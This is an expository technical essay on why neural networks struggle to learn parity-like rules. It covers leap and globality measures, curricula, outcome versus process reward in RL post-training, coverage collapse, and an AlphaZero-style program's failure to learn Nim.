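The gradient follows the same pattern. Suppose a hidden unit starts with weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the parity, the useful part of the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, which is about $1/d$, so all three have to grow together from almost nothing. For the staircase, $x_1$ correlates with the target by itself, so $w_1$ grows immediately. The gradient on $w_2$ includes a part proportional to $w_1$, so $w_2$ grows next. Then $w_3$ grows, because its gradient includes a part proportional to $w_1w_2$.

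*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) analysed this pair and proved that, in the training regime studied, a two-layer network can learn the staircase but not the parity from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the comparison to other functions with a measure called the leap. Write the function as a sum of products of variables, as above, and let $S_1, \dots, S_m$ be the sets of variables in the products. Put the products in some order and count how many new variables each one adds. The leap is the largest such number, in the order that makes it smallest:

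$$\text{Leap} = \min_{\text{orders}} \; \max_i \; \left| S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1}) \right|$$

The staircase has leap 1 and the parity $x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 3. The function $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 2, because the second product adds two variables at once. The paper conjectures that for almost all functions with leap $L$, an ordinary network trained on one fresh example at a time needs about

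$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

steps, ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 input variables, that is roughly a thousand steps for the staircase and a million for the parity.

In one experiment with 100 inputs, the target was the sum of $x_1$ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables, so the terms added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables in successive leaps. The network learned the four terms in order, and the error levelled off before each large leap. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using a two-layer network whose layers were trained one after the other. For ±1 inputs they proved a matching lower limit, but only for methods that learn from noisy correlations.

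The leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant variables, and the conjecture assumes that their number stays fixed as $d$ grows. That assumption matters for a function such as $x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{50} + x_1x_2\cdots x_{50}$, which has leap 1 because the single-variable terms reveal all 50 variables. The network still has to compute a 50-bit parity afterwards, which may be hard, as the paper acknowledges.

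Many yes-or-no rules also have leap 1. Suppose the answer is yes exactly when three particular bits are all 1. The answer is then yes for a quarter of the random strings in which the first of those bits is 1, and for none in which it is 0. The same is true of the other two bits, so each bit can be identified separately. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) points out that the same method works for monotone rules in general, meaning rules in which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from yes to no. For arbitrary functions of $k$ hidden bits, the fastest known method for learning from random examples takes about $n^{0.6k}$ time.

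### The globality barrier

The leap applies to independent variables, but the tokens a language model reads may depend on one another. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for that setting, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that give a usable amount of information about the answer to a learner that also knows how often each token occurs in the input. "Usable" means that the amount shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. A parity of $k$ bits has globality $k$ if $k$ is at most half of $n$, since any $k-1$ of the bits are independent of the answer.

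The paper's main example, which doesn't involve odd and even numbers, asks whether two points in a graph are connected. The input lists the graph's edges, which form either one ring of $2n$ points or two separate rings of $n$ points. A person can answer by following the ring from one point. But any $n-1$ edges look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least $n$, and a learner that examines fewer edges can only guess. A 10-million-parameter transformer failed to learn the task for rings of seven or more points in 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. Training time also rose steeply with ring size for models with 25 and 85 million parameters.

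On random graphs with 24 points and 24 edges, by contrast, a transformer answered more than 80% of the connection questions correctly after about 2,000 steps. Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it was using shortcuts, such as counting the edges that meet at each of the two points. So the transformer did get partial credit on these graphs, but apparently for using shortcuts rather than working out whether the points were connected.

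Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They proved that training fails for a variant with three rings, assuming somewhat imprecise gradients. The conjecture also implies that transformers should be able to learn the parity of all the bits in a string, which has very low globality because it depends only on the number of ones. But the transformers of Altabaa and colleagues couldn't even fit their training data on this task, reaching between 49.7% and 59.1% accuracy with 8 bits and 65,536 examples. This suggests that low globality isn't enough in practice, though it isn't a strict counterexample, because those models read from left to right and the conjecture concerns models that attend in both directions.

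### How the data can change the verdict

None of these measures belongs to the rule alone. They also depend on which examples the learner sees, and sometimes on their order.

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies data in which most strings are uniformly random but a small fraction are sparse, meaning mostly +1s. Simple averages over sparse strings, as over other unbalanced inputs, contain a signal about the hidden set. But if only 1% of the strings are sparse, averaging over all the data makes this signal a hundred times weaker, and detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many examples.

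A curriculum, which presents easier examples first, avoids the dilution. The trainer starts with the sparse strings and then moves to the full data. The sparse strings can be found by counting the −1s, without knowing the rule. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi proved that a two-layer network can then learn a parity of a fixed number of bits in about $d$ steps. Without the curriculum, a network of similar size trained with noisy gradients needs at least about $d^2$ steps. The proof of this gap assumes that the sparse strings are extremely rare, fewer than one in $d^4$, but in experiments the curriculum also helped in less extreme conditions.

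A curriculum can reduce the number of examples needed far more on tasks that chain many steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies chains of $k$ lookups among $N$ items. An efficient SQ learner that sees only the final answers needs a number of examples that grows as $N$ to a power proportional to $k$. A transformer trained first on single lookups, and then on chains that double in length at each stage, can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in $N$ and $k$.

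Labels for the parts of a task can help in the same way. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to detect whether a list of edges contained a particular edge. The transformers failed to learn this from the final answer alone, but succeeded when every edge had a label. The mix of examples also matters. In the analysis of *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), large connected graphs strengthen one component of the network, while small disconnected graphs weaken it whenever it wrongly links separate parts.

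Slightly unbalanced inputs are sometimes enough to make a hidden rule learnable. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (Arpe and Mossel, 2008) proved that a learner with $k$ sources of examples, each with a different proportion of ones, can learn any function of $k$ hidden bits. For fixed $k$, the time needed is polynomial in $n$, with an exponent that doesn't depend on $k$. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) showed that a small random shift in the average of each input has a similar effect for gradient methods, and concluded that hard cases are rare. This holds for rules with few relevant variables, but for a parity of 25 positions, even strings with a quarter ones left traces of partial progress smaller than one in ten million.

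A learner does best when it can choose its own inputs. It can flip one bit at a time and check whether the label changes, so 51 labels are enough to find any hidden set of bits in a 50-bit string.

### Rules that look random

Better data helps much less with some rules from cryptography. One such rule uses the discrete logarithm, which is defined by a prime $p$ and a secret number $a$ between 1 and $p-1$. The logarithm of $x$ is the number of copies of $a$ that add up to $x$ modulo $p$. With $p = 11$ and $a = 2$, the logarithm of 3 is 7, because seven 2s make 14, which leaves 3 after division by 11. Anyone who knows $a$ can compute the logarithm quickly.

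Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods*, asked whether a network can learn to predict if the logarithm is odd or even. Two different values of $a$ usually give almost uncorrelated labels, so finding a number close to the secret one is generally no help. They adapted the gradient argument for parities and proved that

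$$\mathbb{E}_a \left\| \nabla L_a(w) - \mathbb{E}_{a'} \nabla L_{a'}(w) \right\|^2 \le \frac{c\,G(w)^2 \ln p}{\sqrt{p}}$$

Here $L_a$ is the average loss when the secret number is $a$, $G(w)$ is defined as in the theorem for parities, and $c$ is a constant. Ignoring $c$, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is at most about $10^{-18}\,G$ for a typical 256-bit prime. For a 64-bit prime it could be as large as $10^{-4}\,G$, which doesn't rule out learning. The true figure is probably smaller, because in measurements with primes from 300 to 3,000 the variance shrank faster than the bound. In training runs, a three-layer network was less likely to succeed with longer primes.

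This result requires no unproved assumption about cryptography. It also holds for the versions of the discrete logarithm that protect real messages, where nobody knows a fast way to compute the logarithm. But it covers only gradient methods and assumes limited precision, as the parity results do.

Pseudorandom functions are hard for every efficient method. A pseudorandom function family contains one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no efficient algorithm without it can tell the function from a truly random one, even after choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Servedio explains why nobody can learn such a function efficiently:

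1. Suppose an efficient learner exists, and let it study an unknown function that is either pseudorandom or truly random.
2. Test its predictions on new inputs.
3. If the function is pseudorandom, the predictions are usually right. If it is truly random, they are right only about half the time, because earlier outputs reveal nothing about new ones.
4. The test therefore separates the two kinds of function, which contradicts the definition.

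Neither a curriculum nor the freedom to experiment helps here, unless it leaks information about the key. An $n$-bit key allows only $2^n$ functions, and a modest number of examples usually singles one out, so lack of data isn't the obstacle. The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves a kind of converse, that a typical class of circuits contains pseudorandom functions if it is hard to learn.

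### How common are such rules in useful work?

One view is that these examples are mostly curiosities, because useful tasks tend to have informative parts. A program may pass its tests only if five functions are all correct, but correcting one of them rarely makes success less likely, so the task is close to monotone. Real inputs are also seldom perfectly balanced, and work by Cornacchia and colleagues suggests that a little imbalance is often enough for learning. Monotone tasks can still be hard when success requires many things at once, but they are hard because success is rare, and partial credit or easier examples can help with that.

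The opposing view is that exact invariants turn up in ordinary technical work. Each bit of a cyclic redundancy check, a common checksum for files and network messages, is the parity of a fixed set of the message's bits, or its opposite. When someone multiplies out a long expression, the final sign is correct only if the number of sign errors is even. In the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles around a frame, exactly half of all arrangements are solvable, and swapping any two tiles makes a solvable arrangement unsolvable. Proofs about such puzzles often depend on finding an invariant of this kind.

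Barak and colleagues left open how often language tasks and programming contain searches like parity, and nobody seems to have measured this well since. The first view is probably right about most tasks, but an average is a poor guide to a task in which one wrong bit ruins the result. Even in such a task, the learner rarely has to discover the rule from pass-or-fail scores. Textbooks describe the standard checksums, and a programmer who encounters an undocumented one can change a single bit of the message and see which bits of the checksum change.

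## When does scoring only the result make learning exponentially slower?

Networks fail to learn parity even when every training example comes with the right answer. Outcome reward usually carries less information than a right answer, but for yes-or-no questions it reveals the right answer, so it doesn't make such rules harder to learn. If a learner answers "even" and gets a reward of 0, the right answer was "odd". A program could answer "even" to 60 random 50-bit strings, work out the labels from the rewards and find the hidden set of bits by Gaussian elimination.

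Policy gradient methods can't exploit this, for the same reason that ordinary gradient training can't. Write the two answers as +1 and −1. Let $m_w(x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $w$ answers +1 to the string $x$, minus the probability that it answers −1. If $\chi_S(x)$ is the true parity, the model is right with probability $(1 + \chi_S(x)\,m_w(x))/2$. The average reward $J$ and its gradient are therefore

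$$J(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,m_w(x)], \qquad \nabla J(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,\nabla m_w(x)]$$

The gradient consists of correlations between the label and functions that are the same for every hidden set, so the SQ bound covers it.

With more than two options, a wrong guess rules out only one of them, but the increase in mistakes is still modest. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives a method for a standard linear model with $k$ options that learns from rewards alone. The guaranteed limit on its mistakes is only about $k$ times the limit for a learner that sees the labels.

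### Long answers

The number of attempts needed grows much faster with the length of the answer. If a response has $N$ tokens, each token has $k$ options and only one response is correct, a blind guess succeeds with probability $k^{-N}$. With 10 options and 20 tokens, that is one chance in $10^{20}$. A demonstration would show the learner all 20 correct tokens at once, whereas a reward of 0 rules out only one response.

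Process reward can avoid this exponential slowdown. A combination lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most 60 tries.

### When totals reveal the parts

Process reward often has no exponential advantage over outcome reward, though it does for the lock. Suppose the score for an attempt is the sum of the scores for its steps. A learner that sees only the total can sometimes work out the value of each step, just as a shopper who sees only the total on each receipt can work out every price after buying enough different combinations of items.

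*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that if the training data cover the relevant situations and actions well enough, learning from outcome reward needs at most a polynomial factor more data than learning from process reward, where the polynomial is in the number of steps. The paper concludes that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

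Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data. Their guarantee depends on a number called the coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$. It is small if one fixed mixture of situations and actions gives reasonable weight to everything that any candidate policy would do. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, their algorithm needs roughly

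$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps and $d$ measures the complexity of the functions that the learner uses to estimate rewards. This is only about $H$ times a comparable guarantee for process reward. To collect data, the algorithm follows its newest policy for the first $h$ steps and then switches to a fixed fallback policy, and it does this for every $h$. The outcomes then help to separate the contributions of different steps.

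This guarantee is more useful for some tasks than for others. In a small maze, different routes pass through the same squares, so the coverability is at most the number of squares times the number of moves. In free text, the situation is everything written so far, so two responses never share a situation again once they differ. If every response is possible, the coverability is $k^N$, and the guarantee is no better than blind guessing. The guarantee also limits only the number of attempts, not the computing time, and one step of the general algorithm is an optimisation problem that is impractical to solve.

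The total reward can also be uninformative in short tasks. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks whose rewards depend on $d$ hidden numbers. A learner can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with process reward, but with outcome reward, even coming within 0.1 of it takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $d$.

The proof shows that the outcome-only version is as hard as a known search problem, in which the learner picks a direction in $d$-dimensional space and the reward stays flat unless that direction is close to a hidden one. In 100 dimensions, a random direction comes within 60 degrees of the hidden one about once in 20 million tries. The total score can stay flat even if the scores for individual steps are informative, for example if the first step's score rises as the direction improves and the second's falls by the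 same amount. A learner that sees only the total then gets no sign of partial progress, as with parity.

### Coverage

Language models don't start from blind guesses, so the cost of training them depends on how often the base model already succeeds. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with a quantity they call coverage:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p(x)}\right]$$

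Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model's response to problem $x$ is correct or, if rewards are graded, that it gets the highest possible reward. Since $1/p(x)$ is the expected number of samples needed to see such a response, a lower $C$ means better coverage.

Coverage determines the cost of best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This fails on problem $x$ only if all $N$ responses are wrong, which has probability

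$$(1-p(x))^N \le e^{-Np(x)} \le \frac{1}{N\,p(x)}$$

The failure rate averaged over problems is at most $C/N$, so $N = C/\varepsilon$ samples per problem are enough to keep it to $\varepsilon$ or below. With $C = 100$ and a target of 5%, that is 2,000 samples.

The hardest problems dominate this average. If a model solves each of 99 problems half the time and one other problem once in 10,000 attempts, $C$ is about 102. If it can never solve that other problem, $C$ is infinite.

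### Drawing responses and scoring them

Training requires both generating responses and scoring them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that poor coverage doesn't always increase the number of scores needed. In the paper's model, the difference in reward between two responses is a linear function of $d$ features, so each score gives information about unscored responses. The number of scores needed can therefore be polynomial in $d$, however poor the coverage is.

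Generation is different. In the hardest case that Foster and colleagues consider, one hidden response earns a high reward and the base model rarely produces it. An algorithm can search the parameter space for a setting that favours this response, which takes a number of samples exponential in $d$, or it can keep sampling from the base model until the response appears. Foster and colleagues prove that, when $d$ is large, every algorithm in their framework must either draw a number of samples proportional to the coverage or score at least an eighth of all possible responses. The strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model limits how large the first number can be.

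Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the two costs apart:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model.
2. It scores a pair only if the difference between their features is unlike those of the pairs already scored.
3. It fits a linear reward model to the scores.
4. It uses the reward model to decide which further samples from the base model to keep.

The number of samples grows with the coverage, but the number of scores doesn't. This would help most when scoring is expensive, such as when it requires a laboratory test or an expert's judgement. For code with quick automatic tests, generating the samples probably takes more compute than scoring them, so this would save little.

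### The base-model barrier

The linear reward in this model is a strong assumption, because it means that wrong responses can point towards the right one. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study pass-or-fail scoring, where every wrong response earns 0. Their model builds a response one token at a time, with probabilities

$$p_w(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \propto \exp\!\big(\langle w, \phi(x, y_1, \dots, y_i)\rangle\big)$$

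The function $\phi$ turns the problem, the response so far and a candidate token into a list of features, and $w$ is a list of weights. Training changes only $w$, which is like training only the last layer of a language model. Each problem has exactly one correct response. Some setting of the weights, scaled to length 1, gives each correct token a score higher than any alternative's by at least a margin $\gamma$, provided all earlier tokens are correct.

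Given correct responses to imitate, a learner needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ of them to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, however long the responses are. With outcome reward, the method works as follows. The current model tries each problem once. If it fails, the method draws further responses, half of them from the base model and half completely at random, until one succeeds or a limit is reached. It then makes the successful response more probable. If the base model gives every correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$, the number of scored responses needed is about

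$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a target error of 5% and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is 12,000. If $\alpha$ is $10^{-20}$, it is $10^{22}$.

A real base model is good at some problems and hopeless at others. To describe this, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile. If $q(x)$ is the base model's probability of the correct response to problem $x$, then

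$$\mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : \Pr_x(q(x) \le \alpha) \le \varepsilon\}$$

$\mathcal{Q}$ is roughly the base model's success rate on the hardest problem left after setting aside the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. It replaces $\alpha$ in the formula for the number of scored responses needed. Suppose the base model solves 90% of problems with probability 0.2 and the other 10% with probability $10^{-20}$, the rate of blind guessing. To reach an error of 15%, the learner can ignore the hard problems, so $\mathcal{Q}$ is 0.2 and about 1,200 scored responses are enough. To reach 5%, it must solve some of the hard problems, so $\mathcal{Q}$ is $10^{-20}$ and it again needs about $10^{22}$ scored responses.

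The quantile is more informative than the average $C$, which is $10^{19}$ for this base model even though most problems are easy.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better with only outcome reward and samples from the base model. After $n$ labelled examples, ordinary training has an error of about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$. However the pretraining data is used, there are tasks on which the base model does no better than blind guessing on roughly that fraction of problems. Outcome reward can then make the model reliable on problems it sometimes solves, but it can't feasibly reduce the fraction on which the model is guessing blindly.

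Process reward removes the exponential cost. In this model, a process reward says after each token whether the response is correct so far. The learner tries options for the first token until one is right, keeps it and moves on to the next, as with the clicking lock. The number of scored responses is then at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(Nk + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With 10 options, 20 tokens and the same margin, reaching an error of 5% takes about 22,000 scores instead of $10^{22}$. It takes fewer still if the base model usually gets the next token right, even if it almost never gets a whole response right.

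The paper tests this on an artificial task with 128-token responses, 32 options per token and 32 clusters of similar problems. After pretraining, the base model's probability of a correct response was below $10^{-12}$ at the centres of four clusters. It stayed near zero during 4,000 steps of outcome-reward training but rose under process reward. The failure under outcome reward was predictable, because with 1,024 problems per step, about half a million attempts would fall in those four clusters, far too few to see an event with a probability of $10^{-12}$. The experiment also shows that training on the other clusters didn't help with these four.

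The paper also compares two versions of a language model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each problem. The version with further training after pretraining had higher success rates across most of the range, but both versions failed every attempt on some problems. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since 64 failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of 4%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of outcome reward from the effects of other training after pretraining.

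### Making step scores from outcomes

These proofs assume that process reward is always accurate, but somebody has to supply it. A trainer can sometimes estimate it from outcomes alone. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy's advantage function can serve as an ideal process reward. The advantage of a step is how much taking that step, instead of the policy's usual choice, changes the expected final score. To estimate it, the trainer can stop an attempt at that step, let a model finish the attempt many times, and average the final scores.

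This works only if some of the completions succeed. After a correct first token, a 20-token response still needs 19 more correct guesses, so almost all completions fail, just as they do after a wrong first token. Near the end of a correct response, completions succeed often enough to show which next token is right.

Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the last step first and works backwards, restarting from partial responses it has already visited. It receives scores only for whole responses, but how long it takes depends on how well the base model covers each single step. This can be exponentially faster when a response has many steps. The algorithm requires the best policy to be a simple function of the features of each partial response, so in effect the base model's features must already show which partial responses are promising.

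### Losing coverage while the reward rises

Learning can be inefficient even with a good base model, because training changes the model that generates the attempts. Huang and colleagues show that training can make the best response exponentially rarer even while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse and prove that it can happen with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that GRPO builds on.

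Their illustration has one problem and 102 possible responses. One response earns a reward of 1, another earns 0.8 and the other 100 earn nothing. A program that passes 80% of its tests might earn 0.8 under partial-credit scoring. The base model produces the best response with probability 1/16 and the 0.8 response with probability 1/3. REINFORCE raises the score behind each response's probability by an amount proportional to

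$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $J$ the average reward, which starts at 0.329. The 0.8 response is more common, so it gets almost four times the push of the best response. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward has risen to 0.356, but the probability of the best response has fallen from 6.25% to 6.16%. As the best response gets rarer, its push gets smaller. Once the worthless responses have nearly disappeared, the average reward levels off near 0.8, and the best response recovers very slowly.

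In a similar construction, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and stay there grows at least as fast as $e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$. The coverage number starts at 6, so best-of-$N$ would find the best response within a few samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the coverage number rises above ten billion during training, and REINFORCE needs more than 50 billion steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guaranteed minimum number of steps is too small to matter. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling error doesn't cause the slowdown.

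A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the model reach the best policy, and a penalty that weak doesn't pull the model back strongly until the best response has become extremely rare.

The remedy is to use a strong penalty but measure it from a recent version of the model, called the reference policy, and to replace that reference regularly. If training solves each stage exactly, the new policy is

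$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta r(y)}$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. The factor $e^{\eta r(y)}$ depends only on the reward, so the best response gains on every worse one at each stage, however rare it is. In the example with 102 responses, $\eta$ is about 0.78 and the best response gains 17% on the 0.8 response at each reset. REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps cut this to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 steps cut it to 520.

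Real training can solve each stage only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that if the approximation is good enough, then for most problems every later policy still produces a best response at least half as often as the base model did. For simplified versions of several common methods, including GRPO, the total number of samples and steps is polynomial in the base model's coverage. A plateau in training can therefore result from the algorithm rather than from a limit of outcome reward. But resets can't remove the limit set by the base model, because the number of samples and steps still depends on how often that model succeeds.

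It isn't clear how often coverage collapses in practice. The examples depend on graded rewards. With pass-or-fail scoring of a single problem, the average reward is the probability of success, so it can't rise while coverage gets worse. With more than one problem, the average reward can rise even as coverage gets worse. If the success rates on two problems go from 50% and 10% to 90% and 0.1%, the average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.45 while $C$ goes from 6 to about 500. The proof of collapse doesn't cover this case, and the paper demonstrates collapse only in small artificial examples. Some training recipes, including the one for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, already reset the reference, but many others have no penalty for moving away from a reference.

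### What these models leave out

The detailed results for language models assume fixed features. Real training usually changes every layer, so practice on solvable problems may produce features that make unsolved ones learnable. It may also damage features that other problems need. We can't use theorems about fixed features to predict which will happen.

The lower bounds also describe worst-case tasks. Real problems often share methods, so success on one can raise the chance of success on another more than it would in the worst case. Most real tasks also have many correct responses. If $10^{12}$ of the $10^{20}$ possible responses pass the tests, blind guessing succeeds on average once in 100 million attempts, compared with once in $10^{20}$ if only one response passes.

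Agents also differ from these models in that they receive information during an attempt. Huang and colleagues treat a whole response as a single choice and leave tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work. An agent that runs its code after each change gets error messages long before the final score. If the base model can already use those messages, the agent can correct one step at a time, as with the clicking lock, even though the trainer rewards only the finished result.

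## Why did self-play training fail at Nim?

In *AI Challenge* (2017), the logician Harvey Friedman challenged AI researchers to build a program that works out perfect play at Nim by itself. Deep learning programs had recently beaten the best human players at Go, a far more complicated game. But Nim's winning rule consists of parities, and a program that learns by playing against itself gets feedback only on who won. Nim therefore tests how far the theory of parity and outcome reward applies to a real game.

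### The rules and the nim-sum

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winning rule has been known since 1901. Write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying, so that each column of the answer is 1 if the column contains an odd number of ones. The answer is called the nim-sum, and the player to move is losing exactly when it is zero. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

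| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1011 in binary, or 11, so the player to move can win by making it zero. Adding 11 to a heap in binary, without carrying, makes the nim-sum zero, but the move is legal only if the heap gets smaller. The heap of 1 would become 10, the 3 would become 8 and each 5 would become 14. Only the 9 shrinks, to 2, so the one winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9.

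The rule works because any move from a nim-sum of zero changes only one heap, which makes the nim-sum non-zero. From a non-zero nim-sum, a player can always shrink some heap to bring it back to zero. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero once can therefore do so on every later turn, including the turn that empties the board.

Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in every position. By the Sprague-Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game that the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy value:

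$$g(s) = \text{the smallest whole number} \ge 0 \text{ that is not } g(s') \text{ for any next position } s'$$

In a game with a single heap from which players may remove only one or two counters, an empty heap has value 0, a heap of one has value 1 and a heap of two has value 2. From a heap of three, a player can reach only the values 1 and 2, so the heap has value 0 and the player to move loses. If a game consists of separate parts and each move affects only one part, the game's value is the nim-sum of the parts' values. A program that learned Nim would therefore have learned how to combine the values of the parts of any impartial game. But Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, points out that finding those values can be very hard.

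### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It has a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value network, which estimates the result of the game from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). A tree search uses both networks to look ahead. Training repeats the following steps.

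1. From the current position, the search runs a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play, and in each position $s$ it picks the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network rates it, and this rating updates the averages for the moves that led there.
3. The program plays a move that the search has tried often.
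4. After the game, training moves the policy network towards the search's visit counts. It moves the value network towards 1 for positions in which the eventual winner was to move and towards −1 for the others.

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus, proportional to $P$, for moves the search has rarely tried.

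The value network learns only from outcome reward. The policy network learns from the search, which usually plays better than the networks would alone, so each round of training can improve on the last. But the networks also guide the search. If they do no better than chance, the search provides useful information only where it can reach the end of the game without their guidance.

### Five, six and seven heaps

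In *Impartial Games* (2022; final version in *Machine Learning*, 2026), Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program and trained it on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps, whose heaps started with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 counters and so on. The program's network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal memory. Its input was the board, written as a list with a 1 for each counter, a 0 for each removed counter and a −1 between heaps.

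| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy of value network | Accuracy of always answering "winning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the nim-sum rule. On a five-heap board, for any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions are therefore losing, and a program that called every position winning would be right 90% of the time. Zhou and Riis compare their results with a coin flip, which makes the five-heap network look better than we can conclude from its accuracy. If every position was equally likely to be in the test, the larger networks look worse when compared with a program that always answers "winning" than when compared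 with a coin flip. Self-play may explain why these networks didn't even learn that most positions are winning. The players alternate, so about half the training labels are losses.

The policy network gives clearer evidence. On five heaps, its top-ranked move was a winning one much more often than a random move would be, but on seven heaps it was hardly better than random. The program's rating against its earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds on seven heaps before levelling off. A program can therefore get better at beating its earlier versions without learning which moves are right.

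On the starting position of the five-heap game, the policy network put 97.9% of its probability on the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. But on the position worked out above, 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, which differs only in having two fewer counters in the heap of 7, it put 97.4% on taking eight counters from the heap of 9. That leaves 1, 3, 5, 5, 1, and the opponent can then win by taking the whole heap of 3.

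The search didn't correct the mistake, even after more than four million simulations. The value network correctly rated the favourite move as almost certainly losing, which favoured trying other moves. But the winning move had a probability of at most 0.2%, so its bonus in the search was tiny. The visit shares that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search tried it once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. This board has only 2,880 reachable positions, including the starting one, so a program that stored the result of each would solve it almost instantly.

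Search did find the winning move in a six-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10. That move is to take the whole heap of 10, and it was not among the four moves to which the policy network gave the highest probability. But the network gave its top move only 47.4%, which left more probability for other moves. After 65,536 simulations, most of the search's visits were going to the winning move.

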